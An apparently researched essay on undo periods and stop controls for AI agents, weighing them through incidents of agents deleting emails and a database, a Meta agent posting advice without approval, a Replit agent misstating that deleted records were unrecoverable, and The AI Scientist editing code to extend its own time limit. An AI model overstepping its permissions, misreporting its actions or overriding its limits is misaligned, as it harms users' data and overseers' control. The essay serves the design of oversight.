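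Yue took about a minute to go from asking a question to giving an order. Almost all the remaining delay occurred because she couldn't stop the agent from her phone. If the agent deleted 200 messages at a steady rate between 6:00 and 6:04, a stop that took effect at 6:01 would have saved 150 of them. Responding twice as fast, at 6:00:30, would have saved only 25 more, and only with a working control.

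Her messages failed partly because an instruction in the conversation depends on the model to read it and act on it. A stop control should end the program whatever the model does. According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), a version issued soon afterwards added more phrases that stop the agent, including "stop openclaw", with or without exclamation marks, and the exact words "do not do that". The phrase still has to be the whole message, so a frightened user who types a longer sentence may find that it doesn't work, whereas a button would not depend on the user's wording.

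### What undo periods and stop controls can do

An undo period delays the permanent damage. At PocketOS, responding in one minute instead of ten would have saved nothing, but with a 48-hour undo period, even a response after ten hours would have saved the data. An undo period also reduces how often software needs to request approval. In the example based on Horvitz's account, an unwanted action lost 100 units, and the program had to request approval unless the probability that the user wanted the action was above 98%. If undo reduces that loss to 5 units, the threshold falls to 60%. With fewer prompts, the user is more likely to read them.

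A stop control helps when damage accumulates over minutes, as it did in Yue's inbox. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that designers should consider where the person will be when she needs to intervene, and should let the system resume afterwards. Being able to resume matters because an emergency stop can also do damage. An agent halted halfway through moving a database may leave half the records in each place. A user who can pause and resume an agent has less reason to hesitate than one who can only shut it down.

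| Agent's mistake | Working stop control | 48-hour undo |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a database with one command | Too late | Restores the data if someone notices in time |
| Deletes hundreds of emails over several minutes | Saves those not yet deleted | Restores the rest |
| Reveals confidential data | Prevents further disclosure | Cannot recall what people have seen or copied |
| Corrupts records that nobody checks for a week | No help until someone notices | Has already expired |

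Futurism describes another incident at Meta that neither remedy could have reversed. An in-house agent posted technical advice on an internal forum without the approval of the employee who had consulted it. The advice was wrong, and after a second employee followed it, engineers could see sensitive company and user data that they had no permission to view for almost two hours. Restoring the correct permissions ended the exposure, but engineers still knew whatever they had already read. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data. Disclosures, payments and messages to customers need a decision before the action, so a prompt or a fixed prohibition is worth the inconvenience.

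Undo also depends on somebody noticing the deletion in time. Railway emails a restoration link to the account's administrators, according to the support thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, and the volume is unusable until one of them follows it. If an agent deletes a volume at six o'clock on a Friday evening, the 48 hours run out on Sunday evening, before anyone returns to work. Customers would probably report a missing booking database long before then, but an archive that nobody opens at weekends could disappear unnoticed. The user must also know that recovery is possible. Huang recounts a case in which an agent from the company Replit deleted more than 1,200 records and then wrongly told its user that he could not recover them.

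The agent must not be able to override either control. Passi and Singh describe a test of Sakana AI's system The AI Scientist in which experiments exceeded their time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An agent that can empty the trash, or restart itself after a stop, could defeat these controls in the same way without intending harm. A narrower access token would have protected PocketOS more reliably than either control, because Railway's system would have rejected the command.

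If undo covers most mistakes, prompts can be kept for irreversible actions, which appear to be rare. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, although Claude made the classifications and could see each action only in isolation. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would ask its user about eight of them. Identifying those eight is difficult, since at Railway the same deletion could be undone from the website but was permanent when an agent requested it.
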